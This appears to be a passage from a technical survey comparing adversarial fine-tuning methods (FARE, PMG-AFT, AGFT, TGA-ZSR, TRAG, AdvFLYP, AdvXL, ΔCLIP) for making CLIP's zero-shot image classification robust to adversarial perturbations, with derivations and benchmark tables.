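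How closely FARE matches the original CLIP depends on the images. On ImageNet, the FARE version of CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 74.2% on clean images, compared with 74.9% for the original. On EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite photographs, accuracy fell from 62.6% to 25.4%, and TeCoA scored 26.1%. Averaged over 13 unseen datasets, FARE's clean accuracy was seven points higher than TeCoA's, but its robust accuracy at 2/255 was half a point lower. Preserving the embedding therefore helped CLIP keep its clean accuracy but did not improve robust accuracy over TeCoA's at this perturbation size.

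### What the theorem on cosine similarity guarantees

FARE never looks at a text, yet zero-shot classification depends on similarities to texts. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that preserving the embedding preserves these similarities as well. Let *a* be the original embedding of an image, *b* the new one and *t* any text embedding. Then

$$|\cos(b,t)-\cos(a,t)| \;\le\; \min\left(\frac{2}{\|a\|},\frac{2}{\|b\|}\right)\|b-a\|$$

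The proof takes three steps:

1. Scale all three vectors to length one. The change in cosine similarity is the inner product of the text vector with the difference between the two image vectors, so it cannot exceed the length of that difference.
2. Split the difference into two parts, one for the change from *a* to *b* and one for the change in length. Its length is then at most

$$\frac{\|b-a\|}{\|b\|}+\frac{\big|\,\|a\|-\|b\|\,\big|}{\|b\|}$$

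3. Two vectors cannot differ more in length than the distance between them, so the sum is at most 2‖*b* − *a*‖ / ‖*b*‖. Exchanging *a* and *b* gives the same bound with ‖*a*‖ below the line, and the smaller of the two bounds holds.

The theorem covers every text, including class names for tasks that don't exist yet, which answers the criticism of TeCoA's fixed list. Schlarmann and colleagues state it for one image embedded by two encoders, but the proof doesn't require both embeddings to come from the same image. The theorem therefore also holds when *b* is the new embedding of the attacked image.

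However, FARE's distances are far too large for the theorem to guarantee any answers. Cui and colleagues measured an average squared distance of 0.194 between FARE's embeddings of attacked images and the original embeddings of the clean images, all scaled to length one. By the first step of the proof, the similarity to a text could therefore change by as much as 0.44 at a typical distance. Margins in CLIP are much smaller. According to *AGFT*, a clean image's similarity in the original model averages 0.292 to its closest class text and 0.217 to all the candidate texts, a difference of 0.075. Drift in the worst direction could overturn almost every answer.

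FARE nevertheless kept 39.7% of the original model's correct answers under attack, so much of its drift must be fairly harmless. Most of the drift occurs even without an attack, because the encoder had to change to become robust. On clean images, the average squared distance was 0.161, an angle of about 23 degrees. Fine-tuning cannot bring FARE's loss close to zero, so a defender has to decide which changes to the embedding matter most.

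### Matching predictions in PMG-AFT

A change to the embedding does no harm to a classifier if the class probabilities stay the same. PMG-AFT, which stands for pre-trained model guided adversarial fine-tuning, therefore preserves the probabilities. It adds two terms to TeCoA's loss:

$$L = L_{\text{TeCoA}} + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p'\,\|\,q') + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p'\,\|\,p)$$

Here *p* and *p*′ are the new model's class probabilities on the clean and attacked images, and *q*′ is the original model's probabilities on the same attacked image. The Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*KL is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move further apart. Wang and colleagues set both weights, α and β, to 1.

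PMG-AFT departs from the preservation view by giving the original model the attacked image instead of the clean one. Wang and colleagues reason that the new model will keep more general features if it has to reproduce the original's outputs. But the original is easy to fool, so its output may be a poor target. In the cat example, the original gives the attacked photograph 25% for "cat" and 75% for "dog". Once training has raised the new model's probability of "cat" to 69%, its divergence from the original is 0.43, and reducing that would move the new model back towards "dog". The problem may ease as training goes on, because PGD uses the new model's weights to compute its attacks, and the resulting images may fool the original less often.

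Wang and colleagues added the terms one at a time, with Tiny-ImageNet as the source dataset. The table gives averages over 16 datasets, with ten-step PGD at 1/255 as the attack.

| Loss | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA's loss alone | 46.99% | 26.96% |
| With matching to the original model | 58.28% | 28.44% |
| With matching to the new model's own clean predictions as well | 55.72% | 32.04% |

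Training the new model to match the original raised clean accuracy by more than 11 points but robust accuracy by only 1.5. The larger gain in robustness came from a second loss term, which trains the new model to treat clean and attacked images alike and does not involve the original model. Wang and colleagues do not report results for this second term alone, so it may need the first to work well. Still, like FARE's results, the experiment supports preservation mainly as a way to protect clean accuracy.

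Wang and colleagues also tried matching features instead of probabilities, which did much worse. Using squared distances between features in the second-to-last layer gave 22.90% robust accuracy and 38.32% clean accuracy. This isn't evidence against FARE, which matches the attacked image's embedding to the original model's embedding of the clean image. Wang and colleagues presumably used features of the attacked image as the target, as in the rest of their method, and an attack can distort features as much as it distorts predictions.

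### Soft targets in AGFT

AGFT (alignment-guided fine-tuning) uses the original model's predictions on clean images as its training target, instead of labels. *AGFT* argues that one-hot labels treat CLIP as an ordinary classifier. Training on them pulls an image towards one text and pushes it away from all the others, however closely related, which destroys the relative similarities that CLIP needs for classes outside the source dataset. For the cat photograph, the original model predicts 92% "cat" and 8% "dog", so the new model is trained to keep the photograph much closer to "dog" than to "truck".

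Training on a soft target also has a stopping point, unlike training on a one-hot label, because the loss is lowest when the new model's probabilities equal the target.

Copying the original's predictions exactly causes a different problem, according to *AGFT*. Besides the relations between classes, they contain the original model's confidence, which may be too high for a model that has to resist attacks. In the measurements, every adversarially fine-tuned model was less confident than CLIP. AGFT therefore softens the target. With *u* for the original embedding of the clean image and *u*′ for the new embedding of the attacked one, its loss is

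$$L=-\sum_j q_j\log p'_j,\qquad q_j=\frac{e^{\gamma s\,w_j\cdot u}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma s\,w_k\cdot u}},\qquad p'_j=\frac{e^{s\,w_j\cdot u'}}{\sum_k e^{s\,w_k\cdot u'}}$$

In the main experiments, γ is 0.4 and the scale *s* is 180, compared with 100 in CLIP. The target for the cat photograph becomes 85% "cat" and 15% "dog".

The formulas show what the new model has to do to meet such a target. The two sets of probabilities are equal when, for every pair of classes,

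$$(w_i-w_j)\cdot u' \;=\; \gamma\,(w_i-w_j)\cdot u$$

The model must shrink all the margins to 40% of their original size. "Cat" would still rank first, but its lead over "dog" would fall from 0.024 to about 0.010. On clean images, the measured gap between the closest text and the average text was 0.075 in CLIP and 0.029 in AGFT, or 39% of the original, which is close to the expected 40%. Under attack, AGFT's gap fell only slightly, to 0.027.

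This also explains why AGFT can drift further than TeCoA and still keep more of CLIP's correct answers. Shrinking every margin in proportion moves the embeddings a long way without changing the order of the classes. *AGFT* describes its aim a little differently, as keeping each text's share of an image's total similarity, but the loss does not do that. The ratio of the closest text's similarity to the average text's similarity fell from 1.35 in CLIP to 1.20 in AGFT.

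To check whether the original CLIP's ranking of classes was preserved, *AGFT* compared its five highest-ranked classes for each image with CLIP's. The score is the number of classes in both lists divided by the number in either list, so lists that share four classes score 67% and lists that share three score 43%. AGFT averaged 62.5% on clean images and 56.1% under attack, compared with 48.0% and 43.0% for TeCoA.

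Most of AGFT's gain over TeCoA comes from using a soft target. Under twenty-step PGD at 1/255, TeCoA's average robust accuracy was 38.5%. AGFT reached 45.1% with CLIP's own scale and no further softening, and 46.6% with the chosen settings. Setting γ to 0.2 at CLIP's scale softened the target too much. Clean accuracy rose to 63.2%, but robust accuracy fell to 33.3% because a very flat target barely separates the right class from the others.

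The drawback of training without labels is that the new model inherits the original's mistakes. TeCoA raised CLIP's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 59.5% to 63.5%, whereas AGFT raised it only to 60.1%. The smaller gain is a disadvantage for someone who wants a better ImageNet classifier, but it fits the goal of preserving the pretrained model.

### Matching attention maps

TGA-ZSR preserves a text-guided attention map, which shows which parts of an image match the text, whereas embeddings and predictions describe the image as a whole. To compute the map, it takes the inner product of each image patch's vector with the text embedding of the correct class, arranges the results in a square grid, enlarges the grid to the size of the image and rescales the values.

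*Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* starts from the observation that attacks shift these maps. On some clean photographs of dogs, the map was brightest at the dog's head, but after an attack it was brightest on another object or on the background. The evidence is a set of selected examples, which does not show that the shift causes the wrong answer. An attack that changes the image embedding has to change the patch vectors used to compute it, so the map would shift whether or not the shift caused the error.

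The loss compares three maps, all for the text of the correct class. With *A*₀ for the original model's map and *A* for the new model's, and *x*′ for the attacked image, it is

$$L = L_{\text{TeCoA}} + \alpha\,\|A(x')-A_0(x)\|_2 + \beta\,\|A(x)-A_0(x)\|_2$$

The α term moves the map of the attacked image towards the original model's map of the clean image. The β term keeps the new model's map of the clean image close to the original model's map, and uses no attacked images. The main experiments use α = 0.08 and β = 0.05.

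Adding the α term to TeCoA's loss raised average robust accuracy from 29.45% to 31.71%, and then adding the β term raised it to 41.96%. Clean accuracy rose from 44.97% to 56.48% over both steps. The β term improves robustness without using attacked images, partly because it prevents many errors on clean images, and a model that misclassifies a clean image usually misclassifies the attacked version too.

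However, these figures come from PGD attacks. Under AutoAttack, a harder test, the method scored 30.86%, almost the same as PMG-AFT's 30.78%, after leading it by more than nine points under PGD. The AutoAttack tests also used a β of 0.009 instead of 0.05, which reduced the weight of the term that supplied most of the gain. This makes it doubtful that the term adds much real robustness.

Using text embeddings to make the attention maps matters under PGD. With maps from a standard method that uses no text embedding, robust accuracy was 29.47%. The paper calls this comparable to PMG-AFT and takes it as support for the rest of the method. But TeCoA's loss without any maps scored 29.45%, so matching the text-free maps added only 0.02 percentage points.

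Yu, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Complementary Text-Guided Attention for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, extended TGA-ZSR because they found that its maps sometimes highlight the wrong part even of a clean image. Preserving such a map would preserve the error. Their version, Comp-TGA, computes another map with the text "This is not a photo of a {label}", which they expect to highlight the background. It then multiplies the ordinary map by one minus this background map, patch by patch:

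$$A_{\text{comp}}(x) = A(x)\odot\big(1-A_{\text{non}}(x)\big)$$

A patch that scores 0.9 for the class and 0.2 for the background text keeps a value of 0.72. If a background patch mistakenly scores 0.6 for the class but scores 0.9 for the background text, its value drops to 0.06. The rest of the loss is the same as in TGA-ZSR.

With the ordinary maps alone, Yu and colleagues measured 41.45% robust and 56.48% clean accuracy, compared with 44.46% and 55.44% for the combined maps. A simpler text, "This is the background of the photo", gave 43.24% and 55.10%, so more than half of the robustness gain does not depend on negating the class name. Under AutoAttack, again with adjusted weights, Comp-TGA scored 31.41%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their improvement against such attacks is limited.

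Attention matching preserves CLIP only partially, because it restricts every patch vector only along the direction of one text embedding. The final embedding can still change in other ways. Cui and colleagues found that TGA-ZSR's embeddings drifted further from the originals than those of any other method they tested, with an average squared distance of 0.695 under attack.

### Which directions of drift each loss penalises

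Cui and colleagues compared feature matching and prediction matching by asking how much each penalises a given drift *d*. They scale all embeddings to length one. Feature matching gives

$$L_{\text{feature}} = \|d\|^2 = d^{\top} I\, d$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. A drift of a given length costs the same in every direction, whether or not it affects any classification. This protects relations to all texts, including unknown ones, but it spends as much effort on harmless drift as on harmful drift.

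For prediction matching, Cui and colleagues expand the divergence between the original clean probabilities *p* and the new model's probabilities around the point of no drift. For small drifts,

$$L_{\text{prediction}} \approx \tfrac12\, d^{\top} H\, d,\qquad H=\frac{s^2}{2}\sum_i\sum_j p_i\,p_j\,(w_i-w_j)(w_i-w_j)^{\top}$$

Each pair of candidate texts adds a penalty for drift along the difference between them. The product of the two probabilities sets its weight. Writing out the matrix product gives

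$$L_{\text{prediction}} \approx \frac{s^2}{4}\sum_i\sum_j p_i\,p_j\,\big[(w_i-w_j)\cdot d\big]^2$$

The expression in square brackets is the change in the margin between classes *i* and *j*.

In the cat example, the attack reduced the lead of "cat" over "dog" by 0.035, and the product of the two probabilities is 0.076, so the formula gives a penalty of about 0.47. A change in the lead of "cat" over "truck" adds almost nothing to the penalty, because the probability of "truck" is practically zero. If the embedding instead moved the same distance along a third dimension, in which the three texts do not differ, feature matching would still give a penalty of 0.003. Prediction matching would give almost none, even though the classes of a new task might differ in that dimension.

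Prediction matching therefore has the same blind spots as TeCoA's loss, though its target is better. Softening the target spreads the weight a little. At AGFT's settings, the product for "cat" and "dog" rises from 0.076 to 0.13, but "truck" still gets effectively no weight.

The quadratic formula for prediction matching is only a rough guide at realistic distances. In the cat example, a drift of only 0.055 gives an exact divergence of 1.00, more than twice the estimate, and fine-tuned models typically drift by 0.4 or more. The formula applies even less directly to PMG-AFT, which compares the new model with the original's output on the attacked image. The main point does not depend on the approximation, because class probabilities change only when the differences between similarities change, however large the drift.

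To measure how widely a loss spreads its penalties, Cui and colleagues used the eigenvalues λ of its matrix, which are the weights it puts on a set of perpendicular directions. For embeddings with 512 dimensions, the normalised participation ratio is

$$\frac{\big(\sum_k\lambda_k\big)^2}{512\sum_k\lambda_k^2}$$

It equals 1 when all the weights are equal, as in feature matching, and 1/512 when all the weight is on one direction. Prediction matching had low values. They also compared each matrix with the covariance of the class texts in a new task, which shows the directions in which those texts differ most. The matrix from their own method resembled this covariance more closely than the matrices from feature matching and prediction matching did.

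One remedy is to use both losses together. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) does this while training on images and captions from the web, on the grounds that fine-tuning on a classification dataset is too unlike CLIP's pretraining. In Cui and colleagues' measurements, mixtures often covered more directions than their method but generally matched the new tasks' texts less well. That comparison somewhat favours their method, because they build its matrix from the text encoder and then judge it against text embeddings from the same encoder.

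### TRAG's use of the text encoder's responses

Textual Response-Aware Guidance (TRAG) searches for directions that matter to language without using a list of rival classes. It starts from a known text, such as "cat", and examines how the output of CLIP's text encoder would change if the input changed slightly. Cui and colleagues assume that texts with related meanings are likely to differ in the directions where the output changes easily, and that drift in those directions could cause the texts to be confused with one another.

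The method has two stages. The first is carried out once, before fine-tuning, for each text in a known set called anchors. In the main experiments, the anchors are the 1,000 ImageNet class names.

1. Split the anchor text into tokens, the pieces of text that the encoder reads, and take the input vector of each token.
2. Compute the Jacobian matrix *J*, which gives the change in the text embedding for any small change in these input vectors.
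3. Decompose *J* into perpendicular directions in the shared embedding space, the columns of a matrix *U*, and the sizes of the encoder's responses along them, the diagonal entries of a matrix Σ.
4. Build the anchor's constraint matrix from these directions and sizes. With *n* for the number of tokens,

$$W = \frac{U\,\Sigma\,U^{\top}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The second stage takes place during fine-tuning, for each image.

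5. Ask the original CLIP how similar the clean image is to each anchor, and turn the similarities into weights π*ⱼ* that add up to one, exactly as in zero-shot classification.
6. Combine the anchors' matrices with these weights and rescale the result, so that every image has the same total penalty weight:

$$M_x = \frac{512\,\sum_j \pi_j W_j}{\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathrm{tr}(W_j)}$$

Here tr is the trace, the sum of the weights on all directions.

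7. Add the penalty for the image's drift to an ordinary training loss, such as TeCoA's:

$$L = L_{\text{TeCoA}} + \lambda\, d^{\top} M_x\, d$$

During training, the attack targets the whole sum, and λ is set to 15. If *M* were the identity matrix, the penalty would be plain feature matching with the same total weight. TRAG therefore keeps the target of feature matching but distributes the weight differently among directions.

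The fourth step makes each penalty proportional to the size of the encoder's response, and Cui and colleagues prove that this is the best choice under their assumptions. Suppose the text embedding moves by *r*, and consider the image's preference between the anchor and the changed text. A drift *d* alters that preference by *r* · *d*. For each possible *r*, take the worst drift that the penalty allows, and average the squared damage. If the encoder's responses along perpendicular directions have average squares *k* and the penalty puts weights *q* on the same directions, the average damage is

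$$\sum_i \frac{k_i}{q_i}$$

If the weights have a fixed total, this sum is smallest when each *q* is proportional to the square root of *k*, the typical size of the response.

For example, two directions might have response sizes of 0.3 and 0.1, with squares of 0.09 and 0.01. If the total weight is 2, equal weights of 1 and 1 give an average damage of 0.10. Weights proportional to the squares, 1.8 and 0.2, also give 0.10, because they put too little weight on the weaker direction. Weights proportional to the response sizes, 1.5 and 0.5, lower the average to 0.08.

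Because text embeddings have length one, a small change to an embedding is always at right angles to the embedding itself. An anchor's matrix therefore puts no weight on drift along the anchor's own embedding. Such drift changes the image's similarity to the anchor and to its close relatives by nearly the same amount, so it does not affect the choice between them.

Cui and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning CLIP with different penalties and keeping the rest of the training the same. They compared each fine-tuned model under attack with the original model on clean images, using the 15 unseen datasets from their other measurements of drift.

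| Penalty | Average squared drift | Divergence from original predictions | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | 0.209 | 1.127 | 44.56% |
| Prediction matching | 0.346 | 1.073 | 45.49% |
| TRAG | 0.271 | 0.995 | 46.26% |

Feature matching kept the embeddings closest to the originals but preserved the fewest correct answers, while TRAG allowed more drift and preserved the most. The analysis of directions predicts this order, though the gaps are less than two points and the choice of penalty clearly isn't decisive. Feature matching here also did better than FARE, which kept 39.70% with even less drift. The difference may come from the TeCoA loss used with the penalty in this experiment, or from other training settings.

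TRAG combines preservation with the language view by using both of CLIP's encoders. The original image encoder determines where each embedding should stay, and the text encoder determines which departures are penalized most. TRAG still uses the class names in TeCoA's loss, but its penalty also covers directions in which none of the listed class names differ.

The assumption about small changes to the input is the weakest part of the argument. Cui and colleagues treat all changes to the token vectors as equally likely, but most such changes do not turn "cat" into any real word. They call the responses proxies for variations in meaning, but the responses may correspond only loosely to those variations. When they randomly reassigned the matrices among the anchors, so that "cat" might receive the matrix for "fire engine", average robust accuracy fell by only about a third of a point.

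## The view that breadth of adversarial training data decides transfer

FARE, AGFT and TRAG change the loss but normally keep ImageNet as the source dataset. On the breadth view, this choice limits how well robustness transfers in all three, because photographs of a thousand classes are too narrow a training set, whatever the loss. The proposed remedy is adversarial training on a wider range of images and texts, either by fine-tuning CLIP on web data or by training a new model on attacked images from the start.

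Some of the evidence already discussed supports this view. Adversarial training mainly protects the differences between class vectors that the source dataset uses, so more varied texts would protect more of them. Unfamiliar images are a separate problem, since Nern and colleagues found that attacks moved the features of a robust ImageNet network about twelve times as far on enlarged CIFAR-10 images as on ImageNet images. If breadth decides transfer, more varied training images should improve it even when the loss, the model and the amount of training stay the same, and they should help most on tasks unlike ImageNet.

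### AdvFLYP's training on web pairs

In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues object that TeCoA trains on ImageNet, which is unlike the data CLIP learned from. They also object that TeCoA pulls every photograph of a dog towards the same sentence, whereas each image in pretraining had its own text. Their method, AdvFLYP, in effect resumes CLIP's pretraining on attacked images. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so the researchers drew one million image–text pairs at random from LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million pairs from the web. Their sample is more varied than ImageNet but slightly smaller than its 1.28 million images.

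A preliminary test without attacks supports the first objection. Fine-tuning CLIP on 100,000 web pairs barely changed its average accuracy on 14 other datasets, from 62.0% to 62.1%. Fine-tuning on 100,000 ImageNet images lowered it to 60.5%.

AdvFLYP uses CLIP's contrastive loss on attacked images instead of clean ones. The loss for matching an image to its caption depends only on the change to that image, but the loss for matching a caption to its image depends on the changes to every image in the batch, because the caption is compared with all of them. An attacker can therefore raise the loss by altering a photograph of a dog to match the caption of a cat photograph. This is why AdvFLYP optimises the changes to all the images in a batch jointly, while TeCoA attacks each image separately.

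Web captions are noisy, and Xing and colleagues worry that attacks based on them distort the image embeddings enough to damage the encoder. The full version of AdvFLYP adds two penalties. With *u* and *u*′ for the new model's embeddings of the clean and the attacked image, and *u*′₀ for the original model's embedding of the attacked image, the feature penalty is the average over the batch of

$$\|u'-u_0'\|+\|u'-u\|$$

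The other penalty makes the same two comparisons between probabilities over the batch's captions. It uses PMG-AFT's two matching terms, with captions in place of class names. As in PMG-AFT, the target is the original model's output on an attacked image.

### Results on 14 datasets

Xing and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/32 with two PGD steps at 1/255 and kept the text encoder frozen. Training the text encoder as well reduced robust accuracy by almost four points. The table shows averages over 14 datasets other than ImageNet, under AutoAttack at three perturbation budgets.

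| Method | Source dataset | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | ImageNet | 51.35% | 32.17% | 16.57% | 2.49% |
| PMG-AFT | ImageNet | 54.25% | 33.89% | 17.00% | 2.26% |
| FARE | ImageNet | 59.45% | 20.97% | 3.42% | 0.14% |
| AdvFLYP, no penalties | Web pairs | 54.27% | 34.94% | 19.01% | 4.15% |
| AdvFLYP, both penalties | Web pairs | 55.84% | 37.74% | 20.35% | 3.98% |

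At 1/255, using only the penalty on probabilities raised robust accuracy to 37.40%, and using only the penalty on features raised clean accuracy to 57.50%. Adding both penalties to TeCoA gave only 33.88% robust accuracy, so the penalties do not explain AdvFLYP's lead.

Some of the results on individual datasets fit the breadth view. On car models, of which ImageNet has hardly any, the full version of AdvFLYP scored 24.6% under AutoAttack at 1/255, and PMG-AFT scored 14.5%. On pet breeds, which ImageNet covers in detail, PMG-AFT led 62.4% to 59.9%. The CIFAR-10 result fits less well, because AdvFLYP led by 11 points even though most CIFAR-10 classes also occur in ImageNet. On satellite photographs, both methods scored close to the 10% expected from guessing.

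Clean and robust accuracy both rose steadily with the number of web pairs. With 100,000 pairs, the full version of AdvFLYP reached 31.79% robust accuracy, slightly below TeCoA on all of ImageNet, and with a million it reached 37.74%. But a larger random sample is also more varied, so this trend cannot show whether variety or quantity matters.

Batches of fewer than 256 pairs gave poor clean accuracy and robustness, presumably because each image was compared with too few wrong captions. Batches of 512 and 1,024 improved clean accuracy but reduced robustness. Xing and colleagues suggest that a joint attack on more images is harder to optimise, which makes the adversarial examples weaker. If so, more PGD steps might recover the lost robustness.

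### Web images or individual captions

AdvFLYP differs from TeCoA in its images, texts and loss. Xing and colleagues ran further experiments on ImageNet that partly separate the effects of these differences. Using the contrastive loss with ordinary class names gave 31.23% robust accuracy, slightly less than TeCoA, so the loss alone does not help.

They then had a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, describe each ImageNet image in at most 50 words, and trained on these captions with the contrastive loss and both penalties. Robust accuracy rose to 36.93%. About three points of the full method's 3.85-point lead over PMG-AFT therefore don't require web images, and the web pairs add the other 0.8. Web images may be able to help more than this, because there were fewer web pairs and their original captions are noisier than the generated ones.

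The differences on individual tasks are also larger than the small difference in the average, and they go in both directions. Web pairs did better on car models (24.6% against 19.3%) and on scenes (34.4% against 29.0%). Captioned ImageNet did better on pet breeds (65.0% against 59.9%) and on the everyday objects of STL-10 (82.4% against 78.5%). At this scale, the choice of images seems to have more effect on which tasks become robust than on how robust the model is overall.

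*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) goes against the breadth view by choosing COCO, a smaller collection of complex scenes, over ImageNet and LAION-400M. It argues that COCO's richer text helps a model learn robust features. Its method has higher average robust accuracy than FARE and TeCoA. But all the methods in that comparison train on COCO, so it compares the methods fairly but doesn't show whether COCO works better than the larger datasets.

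### The same captions for every method

In the AdvFLYP experiments, only AdvFLYP used web data. Cui and colleagues removed that advantage by training eight methods on CC3M, a set of about three million web images with cleaned-up captions. They used CLIP ViT-B/16 with a budget of 2/255 and tested on their usual 16 datasets. They had also trained most of the methods on ImageNet with the same model and budget, so the two data sources can be compared. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

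| Method | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on CC3M |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 53.38% / 30.18% | 50.89% / 25.90% |
| AdvFLYP | not tested | 57.00% / 28.98% |
| FARE | 60.28% / 32.69% | 59.37% / 30.14% |
| PMG-AFT | 55.58% / 31.21% | 55.51% / 32.46% |
| AGFT | 58.68% / 36.25% | 56.88% / 33.90% |
| TRAG | 62.95% / 39.08% | 61.79% / 35.05% |

AdvFLYP still beats TeCoA, but it falls 3.5 points behind PMG-AFT, which it had led, once PMG-AFT also trains on web data, and it trails AGFT by almost five points. AdvFLYP also trailed AGFT on two other image–text models, scoring 37.2% against AGFT's 40.0% on CoCa and 32.4% against 40.9% on SigLIP. On CC3M, the methods' robust accuracy ranges from 25.9% to 35.1%, a wider gap than any one method shows between the two datasets. If the data decided transfer, methods trained on the same data should score close together.

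CC3M also failed to improve on ImageNet as training data. Of the seven methods trained separately on each, six were less robust after CC3M. FARE's 2.55-point drop is the most informative result, because its loss uses neither labels nor text, so changing the dataset changes only the training images.

The averages favour ImageNet, which is one of the 16 test datasets. FARE's loss adds up to 41 points over the 16 datasets, but its robust accuracy on ImageNet was only 23.8% with the smaller ViT-B/32, so ImageNet alone cannot explain all of the loss. The two ImageNet variants in the average and differences in training length could explain some of the rest. Even so, it is hard to see any benefit from breadth in these figures.

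### AdvXL's training on a billion images

A defender of the breadth view can reply that three million images are still very few next to the 400 million that CLIP learned from. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained models with up to a billion weights on DataComp-1B, a web collection of about 1.3 billion image–text pairs. Their framework, AdvXL, makes this affordable by splitting the training into a long, cheap stage and a short, expensive one:

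1. Shrink the images to 112 or 84 pixels a side and attack them with one or two PGD steps. At 112 pixels, an image has a quarter as many patches as at 224.
2. Train briefly on full-size images with three PGD steps.

In a test with ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, shrinking the images to 112 pixels cut the computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy only from 54.5% to 52.5%. The largest run still took about 12 times as much computation as the best earlier model. It reached 71.0% on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with the earlier model's 59.6%.

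AdvXL's web training uses text much as AdvFLYP does, with a contrastive loss on captions and a pretrained, frozen text encoder. Text encoders of three sizes gave practically the same robust accuracy on ImageNet, between 62.2% and 62.3%.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* also reports how robustness grew as training expanded. The table gives robust accuracy on ImageNet under 20-step PGD, and computation relative to the first row. All the models in it trained on ImageNet as well as the extra data.

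| Model | Extra data | Samples in the first stage | Computation | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | none | 256 million | 1 | 54.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 1 | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 2 | 58.3% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 5 | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 23 | 68.2% |

Only the comparison between the first two rows isolates the effect of breadth. Switching from ordinary ImageNet to ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many images and 19,000 classes, added 1.4 points with the same amount of training. Training three times as long added another 2.2 points. In the later rows, captions replace labels, training gets longer again, and finally the model gets larger.

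The effects of data and model size also depend on each other. Replacing ViT-L with the larger ViT-H improved robust accuracy by only 0.2 points on ImageNet alone, but by 2.2 points with ImageNet-21K. A large model apparently needs more data to benefit much from its size, so the share of the improvement due to data may not be fixed.

All of these figures come from ImageNet, on which the models had trained, so they say nothing about zero-shot robustness. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, took AdvXL's two largest models to other tasks. These image encoders no longer match CLIP's text embeddings, so Malik and colleagues fitted a matrix *W* on clean ImageNet images to translate the robust features *g*(*x*) into CLIP's original image embeddings *f*₀(*x*), by minimising

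$$\|f_0(x)-W g(x)\|_2^2$$

They could then classify images using class names, without labels from the new task. Under ten-step PGD at 1/255, AdvXL's models scored between 40% and 85% on six datasets, including CIFAR-100, pet breeds and pictures of human actions. A ViT-B and a ResNet-101 adversarially trained on ImageNet alone did much worse. The matrix came only from ImageNet, so the robustness on other tasks must come from the encoders. But AdvXL's encoders have 632 million and a billion weights, several times as many as the smaller models, so we can't tell from this comparison whether their size or their data made the difference.

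### ΔCLIP and unseen tasks

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained a complete CLIP-style model adversarially from scratch and tested it directly on zero-shot tasks. The model, ΔCLIP, is a ViT-H/14 trained on DataComp-1B. It first trained a text encoder on clean data in the usual way and then froze it. Half of the captions in the adversarial training came from the web and half from an AI captioner, and an extra loss made the model generate captions as well as match them. Training went through three stages:

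| Stage | Image size | PGD steps | Budget | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 pixels | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 pixels | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 pixels | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

The run took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. The next table compares the resulting model's robust accuracy at 4/255 with that of the TeCoA and FARE versions of CLIP ViT-L/14, both fine-tuned on ImageNet at 4/255. The attacks are two 100-step PGD variants from AutoAttack.

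| Dataset | TeCoA | FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 61.0% | 64.0% | 80.4% |
| Pet breeds | 55.2% | 50.8% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 29.7% | 27.2% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.0% | 16.3% | 43.8% |
| Textures | 16.8% | 17.3% | 45.4% |
| Flowers | 12.4% | 12.2% | 66.8% |
| Aircraft models | 2.0% | 2.4% | 30.4% |
| Car models | 8.5% | 12.7% | 88.0% |
| Satellite photographs | 6.5% | 11.1% | 5.0% |

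The average is 56.3% for ΔCLIP and about 24% for each of the others, a far larger gap than any change of loss has produced. ΔCLIP gains least on the everyday objects of Caltech-101 and most on cars and flowers, which roughly fits the breadth view. Its accuracy on car models is 91.7% on clean images and 88.0% under attack. This result shows that a model can make fine distinctions robustly, although they had looked fragile in every model fine-tuned on ImageNet.

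*Double Visual Defense* attributes the difference to overfitting, arguing that the fine-tuned models adapt too closely to ImageNet because it lacks diversity. The difference could also come from overlap between the training data and the test tasks. The 1.3 billion web images almost certainly include many captioned photographs of cars, flowers and aircraft, so ΔCLIP may already have had adversarial training on most of these classes. In that case, broader data helps because fewer of the test tasks are new to the model, and robustness may transfer to truly new tasks no better than before. This explanation fits the results on satellite photographs, where ΔCLIP's accuracy falls from 37.8% on clean images to 5.0% under attack, worse than guessing among the ten classes.

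This distinction matters for explaining transfer and for anyone working with kinds of images that are rare on the web, though it may not matter much to a user who only wants a robust model.

### Data, model size and compute

Data diversity is also only one of several differences between ΔCLIP and FARE. ΔCLIP's three training stages total 5.76 billion attacked samples, more than 2,000 times the roughly 2.6 million in FARE's two passes over ImageNet. ΔCLIP also has about twice as many weights as ViT-L/14, takes larger images, and was trained on richer captions and, in its last stage, stronger attacks. Training the same model for as long on attacked ImageNet images would show how much of the gap is due to the data, but this would take nearly as much compute as training ΔCLIP.

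The comparisons that come closest to changing only the training data show small effects: gains of 1.4 points from ImageNet-21K and 0.8 from AdvFLYP's web pairs, and a loss of 2.55 for FARE on CC3M. Breadth might matter much more at a billion images than at a few million, especially in a large model. But it is just as possible that most of ΔCLIP's lead comes from how long it was trained.

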